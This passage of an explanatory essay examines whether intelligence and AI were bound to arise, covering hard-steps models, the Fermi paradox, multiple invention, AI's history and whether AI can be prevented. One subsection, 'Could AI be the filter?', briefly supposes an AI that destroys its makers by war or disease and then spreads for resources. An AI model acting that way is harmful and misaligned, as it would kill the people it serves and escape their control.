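When every step is very hard, each λ<sub>i</sub>*T* is small and all the exponentials are close to 1. What remains is λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub>, which is the same whatever the times are. So on planets where every step succeeds, all possible timings are about equally likely, as if someone had dropped *n* points at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and no piece has any reason to be longer than another. On average, then,

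gap between steps = time left after the last step = *T*/(*n* + 1).

With *T* at 5.5 billion years and 1 billion left, *n* + 1 is 5.5, so *n* is about 4.5. Carter thought Earth would stay habitable as long as the Sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years in all, so he found only one or two steps.

The estimate is rough because it is based on a single planet. With only one hard step, there would still be an 18% chance of having a billion years or less to spare. With twelve, there would be a 9% chance of having at least a billion years to spare.

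Five popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion that the formula gives for five steps. But some researchers choose candidates partly for their even spacing, so a good fit partly reflects how they chose them.

### Why the spacing says little about the odds

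The chances λ<sub>i</sub> drop out of the formula for the gaps, so we cannot infer from the gaps how small those chances are. If thousands of anglers each had to catch a trout, then a salmon, then a pike before sunset, on a river where each catch takes a month on average, almost all of them would fail. Among the few who succeeded, the catches would be spread through the day, and the pike would come on average a quarter of a day before sunset. If each catch took a century instead, far fewer would succeed, but their catches would come at the same times on average.

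The chance that all the steps happen within the window is roughly λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub>*T*<sup>n</sup>/*n*!. With three steps, a window of 5.5 billion years and an average wait of 100 billion years for each step, about one planet in 36,000 succeeds. If the average wait is 100 trillion years, about one in 36 trillion does. On the successful planets, the average gap between steps is about 1.4 billion years in both cases.

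Our own existence does not settle how likely intelligence is to evolve, either. Suppose it evolves on half of all suitable planets, or on one in a trillion. If there are enough planets, observers exist in both cases, and every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. We should therefore expect to find that it evolved here, whichever rate is correct.

Some philosophers reject this reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories in proportion to how many observers they imply. A universe with 10 billion civilisations would then start out a billion times more likely than one with ten, other things being equal. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that this assumption would undermine their case for rarity, but they don't adopt it, partly because it would also favour any bizarre theory that implied enough observers. Since there is no agreement on how to count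 observers, our existence is at best weak evidence that intelligence is common.

### The 2021 estimate and the 2025 challenge

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied Bayesian statistics to Carter's argument. They considered up to four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They first assumed that the average wait for each could be anywhere between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Then they updated these estimates using the dates in the fossil record, taking into account that observers can exist only where every transition happened.

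With three transitions, the researchers ended up more than 99% confident that a planet like Earth has less than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Their starting assumption had already made them about 73% confident of this before they considered any dates. The dates are strong evidence against very short waits, but they don't help distinguish long waits from enormously long ones. The estimated chance of intelligence therefore depends largely on the longest wait the researchers allow at the start. They would have had to cap the average waits at 40 billion years to end up even 10% confident that the chance is better than 10%. They consider so low a cap unreasonable, but they cannot rule it out from the fossils alone.

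Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps. Humans can live permanently only where the air holds at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere did not reliably reach until 420 to 400 million years ago. Fire in the open air needs about 88% of today's level. On this account, humans came late because Earth was unsuitable for them during the first 91% of its history, and other steps may also have become possible only after similar environmental changes.

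They give other reasons why a step might appear to have happened only once. The first lineage to take it may have removed the opportunity for others, or other lineages may have taken it and died out. Plants and algae inherited their photosynthetic structures from a merger between cells more than a billion years ago, which many biologists regarded as unique. Then researchers found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that such a merger had happened twice.

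Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated the point about oxygen and ran a version of their model in which land vertebrates, and then intelligence, could evolve only after oxygen had risen. Shorter waits became more plausible, but they still gave over 60% credence to odds worse than one in a trillion. This figure, too, depends on the very long waits they allowed at the start.

The oxygen account also does not explain why oxygen should take about as long to build up as the Sun takes to end complex life, which is part of Carter's coincidence. Mills and colleagues answer that oxygen might rise faster on some planets, and more slowly or never on others. They accept that if its rise on Earth was a fluke, there would still be hard steps, but geological ones. They claim to offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

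Watson's version combines the two ideas. After some steps, he adds a delay during which the next step cannot happen because the planet is still changing. If these delays total *D*, the expected time left becomes (*T* − *D*)/(*n* + 1). Using 1.5 billion years for *D*, he finds between two and three hard steps. His most likely candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

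Observations of planets around other stars may show which view is right. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if Mills and colleagues are right, whereas astronomers will almost certainly find none if Watson is. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane as well, because the two together would be a strong sign of photosynthesis.

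Until we have such observations, the probability that intelligence would evolve again from the first cells could be close to 1 or less than one in a trillion. That range is too wide to support the claim that life on Earth-like planets generally leads to machine intelligence. The separate claim about species that already have science could be true even if such species are extremely rare.

### The empty sky

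If technological intelligence were common, we might expect to have seen some sign of it. Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 where everybody was. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so an expanding civilisation would have had plenty of time to reach us.

The evidence that space is empty is limited. In 2018, the astronomer Jason Wright and two colleagues compared the share of possible radio signals that searches had covered to a small swimming pool's share of Earth's oceans. Searches could easily have missed faint or occasional signals. Limited searching is a weaker explanation for why nobody has settled here, or why astronomers have found no galaxy that looks as if someone has rebuilt it.

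#### The Great Filter

In a 1998 essay, the economist Robin Hanson argued that some obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, must make it very unlikely for lifeless matter to become a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. He listed nine steps in this process, eight of them in our past, and the filter could be at any of them. If the earlier steps are easy, the filter probably lies ahead of us. Fossils on Mars would be bad news because they would suggest that the early steps are easy, provided that life there had started independently and had not travelled from Earth on a meteorite.

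The idea is hard to refute because it leaves the obstacle largely unspecified. Discovering many visible civilisations would refute it. There would also be little reason to accept it if interstellar travel proved impractical, since that alone would explain why nobody has come.

#### Uncertainty

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that our failure to find other civilisations may not be surprising. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying single best guesses for quantities such as the number of suitable planets and the chance that life begins on one. The result is often large, but some of these quantities are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a galaxy contains a million civilisations and a 90% chance that it contains none. The average is 100,000 even though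 the galaxy is probably empty.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in our galaxy, and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, after accounting for the full range of uncertainty and the lack of visible aliens. The analysis does not identify which step is improbable. Its conclusion depends heavily on the possibility that life or intelligence begins extremely rarely, so finding a second independent origin of life would weaken it considerably.

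#### Grabby aliens

Hanson and three colleagues proposed another explanation in 2021. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, which gives life on their planets far more time to evolve intelligence. If intelligence needs several hard steps, most civilisations should therefore appear long after ours, which makes our early date puzzling. They suggest that some civilisations are "grabby": they expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Species like ours can evolve only before the expansion reaches their region.

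Grabby civilisations would have to spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, or we would probably see the regions they had changed. At such speeds, their light would reach us only shortly before they did. By the model's estimate, they already occupy 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

Hanson's model loses much of its motivation if hard steps do not exist, or if red dwarfs, which are small, long-lived stars, cannot support complex life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the same puzzle of why we appeared so early to predict that red dwarf planets are at least 10,000 times less hospitable than Earth. If astronomers confirm this, our early appearance will need no further explanation, but if they find that such planets are as habitable as ours, Hanson's explanation will gain support.

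#### Transcension

Smart's transcension hypothesis, set out in a 2012 paper, holds that intelligence could be common but that sufficiently advanced civilisations always turn inward. He thinks the trend towards smaller and denser machinery eventually leads them to environments resembling black holes. They would lose interest in settling the galaxy because they would have little left to learn from it.

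Smart makes the testable prediction that every young civilisation will leak radio signals for a while and then go quiet. He also predicts that the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where civilisations have had longest to develop, will have fewer planets with signs of life than the outer part. Finding one old civilisation that engineers whole star systems would refute his hypothesis.

The greatest difficulty for Smart's hypothesis is its claim that civilisations always turn inward. A civilisation may contain many groups with different aims, and a single group that preferred to expand could fill a galaxy even if all the others turned inward. Smart needs to explain why no group wants to expand, or why the others reliably stop any that does. The advantages of dense computers do not explain this, since a group could use them at home and still send probes elsewhere for more energy and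 materials.

#### Could AI be the filter?

The suggestion that AI destroys the civilisations that build it does not easily explain why we see nobody. Unlike an asteroid, an AI capable of defeating its makers would still be there afterwards. It would probably have their factories and the knowledge needed to build spacecraft. If its aims required energy or raw materials, it would also have a reason to spread, and we should then expect to see the machines.

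AI could explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations only if it destroyed its makers and then almost always broke down, stayed at home or became invisible. For example, a system might be able to start a war or release a disease but be unable to repair itself once people were gone. Nobody has shown that this would happen nearly every time. The lack of signs is also weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because it could mean that no other species has got far enough to build AI.

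## Once a species has science, does AI follow?

Human history is better evidence than fossils on whether a species with science would go on to build AI, because inventors have often arrived at the same device independently.

### Inventions made more than once

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 cases in which different people made the same invention or discovery at about the same time. At least six men, for example, claimed to have invented the electric railway independently. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is.

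In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton counted more than 260 cases of multiple discovery, in which scientists independently discover the same thing. He also noticed that scholars had been rediscovering this pattern since at least the early nineteenth century. Merton thought a discovery became "virtually inevitable" once the knowledge it required had accumulated and enough investigators were paying attention to the problem (quoted in Simonton, *Creativity in Science*, 2004).

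Duplication also occurs among the most celebrated inventions, which the legal scholar Mark Lemley examined case by case in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). The US Supreme Court found that Samuel Morse and three Europeans had invented the telegraph so close together in time that none could have copied the others. Sawyer and Man had patented an incandescent bulb before Thomas Edison found a better filament for it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed the jet engine at about the same time. Lemley thinks inventions with a single source are rare, and that many of them began as laboratory accidents.

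Some of his cases are weaker than these. The Wright brothers had read their predecessors' work, and the first people to seek patents on the laser all worked in one laboratory at Columbia University. Such cases show that inventors build on each other's work, but not that strangers would reach the same result.

A list of duplicates also doesn't show how common duplication is, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that count both. Structural biologists add nearly every protein structure they work out to a shared database before publication, and in 2.9% of cases more than one team had been working on the protein independently. About 0.02% of US patent applications faced a rival claim to the same invention. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is 2–3% a year, a typical paper erased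 from history would have a better than even chance of not being replaced within twenty years.

Important ideas attract more people. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), by Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one, and for 72, more than one person had succeeded or come close. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent, but his rate of multiple invention is far higher than the rate for ordinary papers and patents. Clancy concludes that the main lines of development in science and technology are robust, but the smaller offshoots are not. Ideas are most easily missed when nobody sees their importance in advance, since few people are looking for them.

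Thinking machines have long been an obvious goal, so a species with science would probably come to develop them. Some of the methods that led to today's AI were much less obvious.

### What chance alone would produce

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching up to pick one of a thousand apples at random. Some apples would have several hands on them and others none. If μ is the average number of people who would make each discovery, the share of discoveries that *k* people make follows a Poisson distribution:

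P(*k*) = μ<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−μ</sup> ÷ *k*!

With an average of one discoverer each, 37% of possible discoveries are never made, 37% are made once and 26% are made more than once. Price compared these proportions with Merton's cases.

| Number of discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Unknown |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
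| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 8 |

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists of discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, reports that the 1,546 cases fitted a Poisson curve, and takes this as a sign that individual discoverers are replaceable. They may be, but the curve also allows for possible discoveries that nobody makes. Hundreds of duplicates could occur even if more than a third of possible discoveries were never made, so duplicates alone do not show that any particular discovery was inevitable.

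For nearly everything to get discovered, the average number of discoverers would have to be much higher. With an average of five, less than 1% of discoveries would be missed, but only about 3% of those made would have a single discoverer. In Potter's sample, 85 of the 190 inventions had no known rival effort of any kind. If all rival efforts count, fitting the chance model to his figures gives an average of about 1.4, which implies that 24% of inventions are missed. If only successes and near-successes count, the average is about 0.9 and the missed share is 41%.

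These percentages are rough, partly because the model treats all discoveries as equally attractive. Merton found 14 cases with five or more discoverers, while the model predicts about four, which suggests that some problems attracted more researchers than others. More importantly, people stop looking once they hear that somebody has succeeded, so the missed share applies to the period before that news would have spread. If nobody succeeded and the search went on at the same rate for four such periods, the share still missing would fall from 37% to 2%. On this model, chance can easily delay an invention but rarely prevents it for good if people keep looking.

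### Shared ingredients

Inventors who come up with the same thing have usually read the same journals and bought the same parts. Kelly's best example of independence is the four-factor formula, which physicists needed to work out when a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. During the Second World War, six teams derived it in secret, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. But all six relied on physics published before the war, including the discovery of nuclear fission. If fission had been discovered twenty years later, all six teams would have been delayed. Their work therefore provides six separate trials of only the last step, because they shared the earlier discoveries.

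As Simonton tells it, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, once described some data to eight applied mathematicians over lunch and asked for a smooth function that would fit. Five found one within minutes, without realising it was the radiation formula that had helped win Max Planck a Nobel Prize. Simon had given them the data and the question, which had taken physicists decades to arrive at.

AI could be unlikely to emerge by a certain date even if each invention it depends on is likely to exist by then. If AI depends on ten inventions, each with an independent 90% chance of existing by that date, all ten would exist in only about 35% of reruns of history. The real chance could be higher, because engineers can often substitute one component for another.

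An invention also does not always follow promptly when its ingredients are available. Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, cites the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that the scientific and technical predecessors of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them.

When scientists lose contact, their research also diverges. Clancy describes research on the First World War, which cut the flow of journals between the two sides. The titles of papers from opposite sides became less alike in each year of the war. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely explored. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on similar problems.

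### Societies that developed apart

Societies with little or no contact make a better test, since they could not borrow from each other. Before Europeans arrived, people in the Americas had been almost completely separate from the rest of humanity for more than ten thousand years. They still took up farming, built cities and, in Mesoamerica, invented writing. Farming began separately about six times worldwide, according to Kelly. Writing arose at least three times, in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica.

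Societies also developed differently. The Inca ran an empire of millions using knotted cords for records instead of written script. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys, but archaeologists have found no wheeled carts in Mesoamerica. Carts were less useful without horses or oxen to pull them.

Kelly tried to measure how closely separate regions followed the same sequence of innovations. He used the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that appeared in each of three Old World regions. Of these, 22 also appeared in the Americas. The order of appearance correlated at 0.93 across the three Old World regions and 0.85 with the Americas included, where 1 would mean an identical order.

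These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Part of the order is unavoidable, because nobody can weave cloth before making thread. The Old World regions also may not have been fully independent. Stone-tipped spears appeared in southern Africa about 500,000 years ago, in East Africa and the Middle East about 300,000 years ago, and in Europe about 250,000 years ago, as if they had passed from one people to the next. The catalogue also leaves out innovations that appeared in only one or two regions.

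Kelly also claims that metalworking always comes after pottery. Yet people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered copper into tools thousands of years before anyone there made pots. If "metalworking" means smelting ore, his rule fits the evidence better, but smelting needs the kind of high-temperature furnace that potters had already developed.

The larger difficulty is that none of these separate histories produced modern science, which combines mathematical theory, systematic experiment and institutions for checking and sharing results. Modern science arguably arose only once, in Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and it drew on Indian numerals, Arabic algebra and Chinese paper. China had printing and gunpowder centuries before Europe, and historians still disagree about why the scientific revolution did not happen there.

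As with technological species, a single origin of science is weak evidence that it was improbable, because science spread around the world within a few centuries, leaving little time for it to arise independently elsewhere. Arguing from farming to AI requires assuming that farming societies usually develop science, but with only one case, we can't tell how often they would.

### Fixed forms and chosen details

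Kelly argues that the broad form of technology is fixed, while people and accidents determine the particulars. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Edison. Kelly concludes that the electric bulb was bound to appear in roughly that period, but that Edison's bamboo filament was not. In *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, from his website The Technium, he names three influences on technology: physics and the tendencies of complex systems, the accumulated weight of past inventions, and free choice. He writes that telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. He credits Smart with a related scheme.

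Kelly separates two meanings of "inevitable". The first, which he considers trivial, is that somebody eventually builds a working example. The second is that the technology also spreads until it dominates its field. AT&T showed a working picture phone at the 1964 World's Fair and sold it commercially, but it attracted only about 500 subscribers and the company gave up around ten years later. Kelly wrote in about 2009 that the repeated attempts to introduce picture phones could mean either that the device was inevitable or that people did not want it. Video calls have since become routine, but on computers and mobile phones instead of special telephones. This fits his view that the general form of a technology is fixed while its details vary.

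The claim of inevitability also has a weakness, which is that it sets no date. In 1974 a believer could have said that the picture phone was merely early, and could have kept saying so indefinitely. A review of Kelly's book in American Scientist suggests that he believes in "something close to platonic forms", meaning that inventions exist in the abstract before anyone finds them. Kelly accepts that nobody can prove inevitability from a single history.

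He also thinks the details often matter more to people than the part that was bound to happen. All six wartime teams had the four-factor formula, but only two used it in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb.

### What was accidental in the history of AI?

How contingent AI's history looks depends on whether one considers the goal of making machines that think, the programmable computers that made it feasible, or the method that succeeded.

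#### The goal

The goal of creating artificial minds is old and widespread. Homer gave the god Hephaestus golden servants with minds of their own, and the Chinese *Liezi* tells of a craftsman who showed a king an artificial man that could walk and sing. Soon after computing became practical, people in different countries tried to mechanise thought. In the 1940s, Konrad Zuse in Germany and Alan Turing in Britain each worked out how a machine might play chess.

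Serious work on AI depended partly on circumstances such as government funding. The British government cut most of its support for AI research after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Researchers elsewhere carried on, and British work later recovered, so the cuts affected who did the research and when more than whether anyone did it.

#### The computer

The evidence that programmable computing developed in parallel is strong. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church separately gave equivalent definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can calculate. Zuse completed a programmable machine in Berlin in 1941, and an American team finished ENIAC, a much faster electronic one, in 1945. A court later ruled that ENIAC's designers had derived part of their invention from another American, John Atanasoff, so Lemley's account supports only two independent efforts,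 Zuse's and the American one.

The components of computers were also invented more than once. Kelly notes that two German physicists in Paris invented a transistor shortly after Bell Labs did. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within months of each other, and Lemley quotes Noyce as saying that if his company had not invented it, someone else soon would have.

Computer designs varied in their details. Nearly all computers use binary, but in 1958 engineers at Moscow State University built one called Setun that used base three, and a Soviet factory made about fifty of them. Computers could also have arrived at a different time. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never completed it, and a century later the Second World War gave governments urgent reasons to pay for fast calculation. The computer looks like a recurring outcome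 once electronics existed, but all of its inventors belonged to one scientific culture, so we can learn little from their agreement about whether electronics had to exist.

#### The method

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, using specialised chips descended from those that draw video-game graphics.

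Several people independently discovered backpropagation, the central technique for training neural networks. It calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that a program can adjust all the connections at once. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed applying it to neural networks in 1974, and several researchers rediscovered it in the mid-1980s. But for decades the results were modest, and most AI researchers worked on other approaches.

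In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. They require huge numbers of simple multiplications, which ordinary processors did a few at a time. Graphics chips do many at once, because a game has to calculate millions of pixels for every frame. Gamers paid for the development of these chips, and in 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released tools that made them much easier to program for other purposes.

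Graphics chips greatly reduced the number of machines needed to train large networks. In 2012 a Google team used 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion connections on images from YouTube. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues trained networks of that size on three machines fitted with graphics chips. Different teams were also working with these chips in parallel. A Swiss team won image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics chips, a year before a Toronto team won the better-known ImageNet contest using two gaming cards.

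Chipmakers had reasons besides video games to build the parallel hardware that modern AI uses. By the mid-2000s, heat prevented them from making single processors much faster, so they put more processors on each chip. The same physical limit would lead engineers to parallel designs in most reruns of history, and scientists and film studios also wanted cheap parallel calculation. Without video games, methods that divide into many simple operations would probably still have gained an advantage, though perhaps later and at greater cost.

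That argument applies to any method that might run well in parallel, not just neural networks. Hooker worries that the lottery reinforces itself, because companies now design chips for the kind of network that already works, which makes it expensive to explore anything very different. A method that needed another type of chip might be better but never be properly tested.

The text used to train AI also became available largely by accident. Billions of people wrote online to talk, sell and argue, and hardly any of them meant to teach a machine. A society with equally good computers but no public internet could have scanned its libraries, but it would have had far less conversation to train on.

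In *The Universe Learning Itself*, Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025) retell the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to machine learning, in the language of dynamical systems. An attractor is a state that a system approaches from many different starting points, close to what Smart calls a developmental outcome. They leave open whether biological and artificial intelligence together are "a generic late-time attractor or a finely tuned contingency". They interpret history and do not claim to predict it, so their account cannot settle the question. The record since the 1930s suggests that, given modern science, the ingredients of AI were likely to recur, but the way they came together depended a good deal on luck.

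### Would another route have led to a different AI?

The game of Go offers a small replay of history, in which two routes led to very strong play that had much in common but differed in style. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat that version by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many opening sequences that people had developed over centuries, then came to prefer some that no human was known to play.

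Both programs, however, had the same aim, because their designers built in the rules of Go, which define winning. The case is evidence about how a route affects a system's methods, but not about whether it affects the system's aims.

Outside games, the route seems likely to matter more. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, so it picks up human concepts, manners and prejudices along with facts. If the rule-based programs that dominated AI in the 1970s and 1980s had reached the same ability, engineers could have read the programs' goals in the code, although they might still have missed what those goals implied. A machine that copied a particular person's brain in detail would presumably start with that person's memories and loyalties. One trained entirely in simulated worlds might become very capable but learn little about what people care about.

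These differences may shrink, because any system that works well has to represent the same physical world, and developers on any route would face customers who want similar things. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on images and on text represent things more similarly as they become more capable. But all the systems they compared were neural networks, and most had learned from data that people produced. Two systems could also represent the world in the same way and still pursue different goals.

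## Can people prevent advanced AI, or only delay it?

This section tests the claim that AI is inevitable in the sense that nobody can stop it now. People who make this claim usually add that opponents can at most delay it. Most of the evidence from past inventions comes from cases in which nobody tried hard to stop the invention, whereas people who want to prevent advanced AI would be trying to stop it while several rich companies and governments try to build it.

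Many of them rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which technology determines social change, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum has more influence. Even the weak form could support the claim about buying time, provided that technical momentum eventually overcomes social resistance.

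### The completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) formulated this view carefully in *The Future of Humanity*. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them.

The condition concerns science and technology as a whole, so it would still be met if every AI laboratory closed but chipmakers, mathematicians and neuroscientists kept working. Bostrom allows that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others. He expects the neglected ones to arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. For example, cheaper computers might one day let a small group train an AI system that once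 needed a national budget.

Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent, effective ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second. Because the conjecture is true only if no such ban succeeds, anyone who uses it to argue that a ban would fail needs a separate reason to expect that failure.

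It also sets no date. Bostrom points out that having a capability does not mean using it. Japan and Germany could build nuclear weapons but have not. In principle, a society could know how to build advanced AI and choose not to build it.

### Competition as the mechanism

In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a reason why refusals to adopt a technology might not last, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies can reject a technology for moral, religious or political reasons. But if the technology makes its users richer or stronger, societies that refuse it tend to lose wars, markets or influence unless they copy their rivals. Over time, this competition eliminates the refusals, even if people would have preferred to keep them.

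Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can therefore both be right, at different scales. Historians who study one ministry or workshop will see people arguing over designs and choosing between them, while those who compare continents over centuries will see mostly the choices that survived competition.

Japan's experience with guns suggests that a country's restraint with a technology can end once a serious rival appears. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country and restricted foreign contact in the early seventeenth century, Japan had no serious military rival, and its gunsmiths made few new weapons for about two hundred years. Historians disagree about how deliberate this restraint was, but it ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades, Japan had a modern army and navy.

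Some systematic evidence also comes from *Technological Change and the International System*, in which Milner and Solstad argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion. They are writing about adoption, and they note that states overwhelmingly use technology invented abroad, so their argument bears more on how fast a technology spreads once it exists than on whether anyone builds it.

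The mechanism also weakens if competition does. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that determinists overlook the possibility of humanity becoming a more coordinated agent. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose which technologies to develop. A determinist can reply that coordination among most countries is not enough if one powerful country does not take part.

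### Mechanize's argument

The boldest recent argument that people can only delay advanced AI is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can hold the water up for a while, but it will reach the valley floor. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it now chooses.

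Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention and the similarity of separate civilisations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because simultaneous inventors draw on the same existing knowledge and tools, and none of the separate civilisations produced modern science. They also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap suggests that AI developers were quick to use the computing power they had, but it would be stronger evidence if companies hadn't been spending heavily to reach that point.

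Barnett and colleagues mainly argue that a technology is easier to give up when it has substitutes. Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because coal, gas and dams also make electricity. Nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, so many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The researchers conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers its users quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They consider AI a powerful example because machines could in principle do any task, and a country that abstained would fall far behind.

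They don't expect AI that only assists people to be a substitute for AI that works without them. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to use it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They think employers who keep people in the process will lose to those who don't.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the claim narrows from technologies in general, which supposedly appear almost as soon as they become possible, to only those that confer a decisive advantage. He calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable because a determinist can always say that an abandoned technology was not decisive. That objection is fair when decisiveness is judged after the event. Barnett and colleagues could meet it by listing decisive technologies in advance, and most people would include advanced AI. But the list would be short, leaving few historical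 cases to test the claim against.

Drago also questions whether the available substitutes are fixed. Wind and solar power used to cost much more than fossil fuels, and governments subsidised them for years until they could compete. He hopes investors can do the same for AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. (He has an interest of his own, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs.) If he is right, governments could weaken the demand for full automation as well as forbid full automation itself. The comparison is imperfect, because a solar panel and a coal plant produce the same electricity, while an assistant that needs a person can't save an employer that person's wages.

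Barnett and colleagues list three more failures of control. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread online. In all three cases, governments tried to contain something that already existed and that outsiders could copy. These failures are good evidence that no government could keep finished AI software to itself for long, but weaker evidence about whether governments could prevent the first system, since there would be no existing design to copy.

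### How much restraint would prevention take?

A simple model shows how slowing AI down differs from preventing it. Suppose five developers are trying to build advanced AI, and each succeeds at a constant rate of 10% a year, independently of the others. The figures are invented. Then

mean wait = 1 ÷ (number of developers × yearly rate) = 1 ÷ (5 × 0.1) = 2 years.

If four of the five stop for good, the mean wait rises to 10 years. That is a large delay, but the chance that the remaining developer has still not succeeded after *t* years is

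P(no AI by *t*) = e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>,

which is 37% after ten years and under 1% after fifty. Any constant rate above zero, however small, makes success certain in the long run. This is the reasoning behind the completion conjecture in miniature.

The result changes if the remaining rate keeps falling. When it starts at λ and halves every *H* years, the expected number of successes over all future time adds up to a finite amount, λ*H* ÷ ln 2. The chance that AI never arrives is then

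P(never) = e<sup>−λ*H* ÷ ln 2</sup>.

With one developer starting at 10% and a halving every decade, this comes to e<sup>−1.44</sup>, or about 24%.

| Developers | Each one's rate | No AI within 10 years | No AI within 50 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Constant 10% | 0.7% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| One | Constant 10% | 37% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Five | 10%, halving every 10 years | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
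| One | 10%, halving every 10 years | 49% | 25% | 24% |
| One | 10%, halving every 5 years | 58% | 49% | 49% |

A slow decline in the single developer's rate is not enough to prevent AI. If the rate fell to half its starting value after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter after thirty, and so on, the chance of no AI would be 17% after fifty years but only 1% after a thousand, and it would keep shrinking towards zero.

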